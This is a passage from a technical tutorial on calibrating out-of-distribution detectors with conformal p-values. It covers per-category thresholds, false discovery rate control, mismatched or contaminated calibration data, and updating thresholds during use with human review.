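This guarantee raises the miss rate. For OOD inputs in space A whose mean lies 10 standard deviations away, the miss rate rises from 11% to about 20% with 100 calibration inputs, but only to about 13% with 1,000. With fewer than 45 calibration inputs, no threshold taken from their scores can give this guarantee.

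The user must fix α before looking at the scores. Someone who compares several thresholds before choosing one needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. Bates and colleagues provide such bounds by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of their corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. Bates and colleagues also give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for every threshold on the raw score, which suits users who prefer to work with log-densities.

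### A threshold for each category

None of this ensures that false alarms fall evenly across categories. In the earlier example with a common and a rare category, a single threshold flagged 49% of the rare one. Separate thresholds, at about −753 for the common category and −804 for the rare one, flag 5% of each. The overall rate then stays at 5% even if the mix of categories changes.

The true category of a new input is unknown, so one option is to group the calibration inputs by the category that the network predicts and calibrate each group separately. This controls the false-alarm rate among inputs that receive a given prediction. To control the rate for each true category, the detector can compute one p-value per category, using the calibration inputs that belong to it, and flag an input only if all its p-values are at most α. An ID input can then be flagged only if the p-value for its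 true category is at most α, which happens with probability at most α. The detector will miss more OOD inputs, because it accepts any input with at least one p-value above α.

Separate thresholds also need far more data. If 1,000 calibration inputs are divided equally among ten categories, each threshold is set from only 100. Each category's false-alarm rate then ranges from about 2% to 9%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one category exceeds 8.9%. With a hundred categories and ten inputs in each, no p-value can fall below 1/11, so a detector with a 5% target never flags anything. ImageNet's 50 test images per category would be enough to set a threshold, but 90% of the resulting rates would fall between 0.7% and 9.1%.

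A compromise is to standardise the scores within each category, using means and standard deviations from separate ID data, and then take one quantile from the pooled calibration set. The overall guarantee still holds because standardising only changes how the score is defined. False-alarm rates will be roughly equal across categories if their score distributions have similar shapes, but this is not guaranteed.

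### When OOD inputs are rare

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs and 1% of them are OOD. It uses the features of space A, and the mean of the OOD features lies 10 standard deviations away.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,900 ID inputs | OOD inputs caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
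| 5% | 495 | 89 | 85% |
| 1% | 99 | 72 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44 | 18% |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer would have to check more than six flagged inputs to find each real OOD input. A better detector wouldn't help much, since even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, 83% of its flags would be false. The only remedy is to lower the false-alarm rate, but that requires more calibration data and makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 34% of the same detector's flags would be false at the 5% rate.

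The share of flags that are false, averaged over repeated use, is the false discovery rate (FDR). A user who judges inputs in batches can control it directly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m inputs in the batch.
2. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable FDR.
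4. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

Unlike the astronomy textbook's rule, this procedure flags many inputs when the batch contains many unusual ones and usually none when it contains only ID inputs.

All the conformal p-values in a batch use the same calibration set, so an unlucky set makes them all too low. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the FDR at or below q on average over calibration sets, despite this dependence. The proof also covers Storey's correction, a common refinement that estimates how many inputs in the batch are ID and allows more flags if there are few.

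The dependence does invalidate other methods, such as Fisher's test, which multiplies the p-values together to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. The correlation between two ID p-values is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect adds up over a large batch. In the large-sample limit, if the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to give false alarms on 5% of clean batches gives them on 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues give a corrected version of the test.

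Controlling the FDR also takes a large calibration set. Suppose q is 10% in the example with 10,000 inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so the procedure can't flag anything unless about 100 inputs score below the entire calibration set. Typically only about 54 would, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. With 10,000 calibration inputs, it would flag about 35, of which three or four would be false alarms. Keeping the list 90% correct would therefore limit the detector to finding about a third of the OOD inputs.

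### Using location, time or group

OOD inputs often occur in clusters. Attacks on a computer network may come within a few hours of each other, and damaged tissue may fill one region of a slide. A detector could therefore flag inputs more readily at some times or in some regions, but changing the p-values in response to the test data breaks the exchangeability that makes them valid.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, solve this problem with a third set of ID data, the mirror set, which is as large as the batch. They pair each test input with one mirror input and proceed as follows:

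1. Compute conformal p-values for both members of each pair.
2. Divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more common. The rule that chooses the weights must give the same result if the two members of any pair trade places.
3. For a cut-off t, count the pairs in which the test input has the lower value and that value is at most t. These are the candidates.
4. Count the pairs in which the mirror input has the lower value and that value is at most t. Since an ID test input is as likely to have the lower value as its mirror, this count estimates the number of false candidates.
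5. Add 1 to the count of mirror inputs, divide by the number of candidates, and choose the largest t for which the ratio is at most q.

This controls the FDR as long as each ID test input is interchangeable with its own mirror, even if the inputs are not all interchangeable with one another. Sun and colleagues report that the method kept the FDR under control on simulated and real data. It requires a lot of ID data, since a batch of 10,000 test inputs needs 10,000 mirror inputs in addition to the training and calibration sets. Because of the added 1, the method flags either no inputs or at least ten when q is 10%.

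### No promise about misses

The discussion so far covers only ID inputs. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

Real density scores can be just as bad. Reehorst and Schniter compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Their Mahalanobis baseline caught only 11.7% of SVHN images, and it did no better than random flagging on LSUN scenes (5.1%) and ImageNet images (4.3%). Their best combination of scores caught 99.3% of SVHN images but only 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images. They set these thresholds on the ID test images themselves, so every detector had the correct false-alarm rate, regardless of how many OOD images it caught.

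Changing the features can reduce misses. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026) trains a network on artificial outliers in its own feature space. To create an outlier, the method starts at a category's mean and moves along directions in which the training features hardly vary. It stops where the Mahalanobis distance is between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration distances, so that the outliers are neither obvious nor indistinguishable from ID inputs. An extra training penalty pushes the scores of real and artificial inputs apart.

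The calibration inputs help shape the network, so they are no longer exchangeable with new inputs. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore reserve a second calibration set for the final p-values.

Their method raised the average AUROC over four datasets to 93.5%, from 84.6% for a network trained without artificial outliers. These results use an energy score computed from the network's outputs. On retinal photographs, the improved network still missed 73% of images of other eye diseases at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The researchers describe their conformal test as exploratory and warn that conformal tests often have little power, meaning that they fail to flag many OOD inputs.

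### Calibration data that don't match

The proof doesn't hold if new ID inputs differ systematically from the calibration set, as the unusual but healthy liver cells did. It also doesn't hold for new patients if the calibration set contains many images per patient, because images from the same patient resemble one another and a new patient's images aren't exchangeable with them. A thousand images from 20 patients carry less information than a thousand from different patients, so the Beta distribution will make the false-alarm rate look more certain than it is. Holding out whole patients for the check in step 4 gives a more realistic estimate.

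If the change in inputs is known, weighting the calibration inputs can correct for it. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generating designs with conformal guarantees, points to extensions of the p-value that do this. They weight each calibration input by how common such inputs are now relative to how common they were during calibration. Suppose the rare category in the two-category example grows from 10% to 50% of inputs. Each of its calibration inputs then counts 5 times, and each input from the common category counts 0.56 times. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate falls from −778 to about −798. Keeping the old threshold would raise the false-alarm rate to about 24%.

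Here two known percentages determine the weights. If the images themselves change, calculating the weights requires the ratio of the new density to the old one at every calibration input. Estimating this ratio in hundreds of dimensions is as hard as the density estimation that caused the original problem, so collecting new calibration data is usually safer.

OOD inputs in the calibration set cause the opposite error. Bates and colleagues assume that the reference data contain no outliers, but few large collections are free of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and score below all the others. The 50th-lowest score is then only the 30th-lowest ID score, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 3%. In space A, the miss rate for OOD inputs 10 standard deviations away rises from 11% to about 15%. With 50 such inputs in the calibration set, the threshold would lie below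 every ID calibration score, so the detector would raise almost no false alarms and miss many more OOD inputs.

The lower the target false-alarm rate, the fewer far-out inputs it takes to distort the threshold. With a target of 1%, ten among 1,000 calibration inputs are enough to push the threshold below all the ID scores, so the lowest-scoring inputs are worth checking by eye. But removing an input just because it scores low makes the threshold too high, so the decision must depend on what the input is.

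### Updating the threshold during use

A simple way to notice a shift is to track the share of inputs that the detector flags. In the example with 1% OOD inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that share should be about 5.8%. If a camera were replaced, or if retraining shrank or stretched the features and the threshold weren't recalibrated, the share could rise or fall sharply within a few hundred inputs. Someone has to look at the flagged inputs to tell whether the ID inputs changed or OOD inputs suddenly increased, because the share alone can't distinguish the two.

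*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) uses such reviews to adjust the threshold continuously. A person labels every input the detector flags and a small random share of those it accepts. The "false positives" in the title are OOD inputs that the detector accepts, so the method controls the miss rate, which conformal calibration does not control.

The random reviews make it possible to estimate how many OOD inputs are missed. Suppose people review all flagged inputs and a random 10% of accepted ones, and find 80 OOD inputs among the flagged and 2 among the accepted. Each of those 2 represents about 10 accepted OOD inputs, so an estimated 20 out of 100 OOD inputs were missed, a miss rate of 20%. The method adds a margin for sampling error to the estimated miss rate and chooses a threshold that keeps the total within the user's limit.

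Such a system learns slowly when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are OOD, 10,000 inputs contain only about 100 OOD examples, and the reviewers see only some of them. The estimate also reflects only the OOD inputs that have arrived so far, so a new kind can raise the miss rate until the random reviews catch enough examples of it.

*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the scoring function together with the threshold. Ordinary confidence intervals fail if the system checks them after every label and acts on the result, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *ASAT* therefore uses wider intervals that hold at all times simultaneously.

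This guarantee assumes that the reviewers' labels are correct and that the distribution of inputs does not change. *ASAT* suggests restarting the procedure whenever a separate test detects a change. The paper focuses on inputs from new categories and leaves changes such as noise or lower resolution to future work, although those changes also affect density scores.
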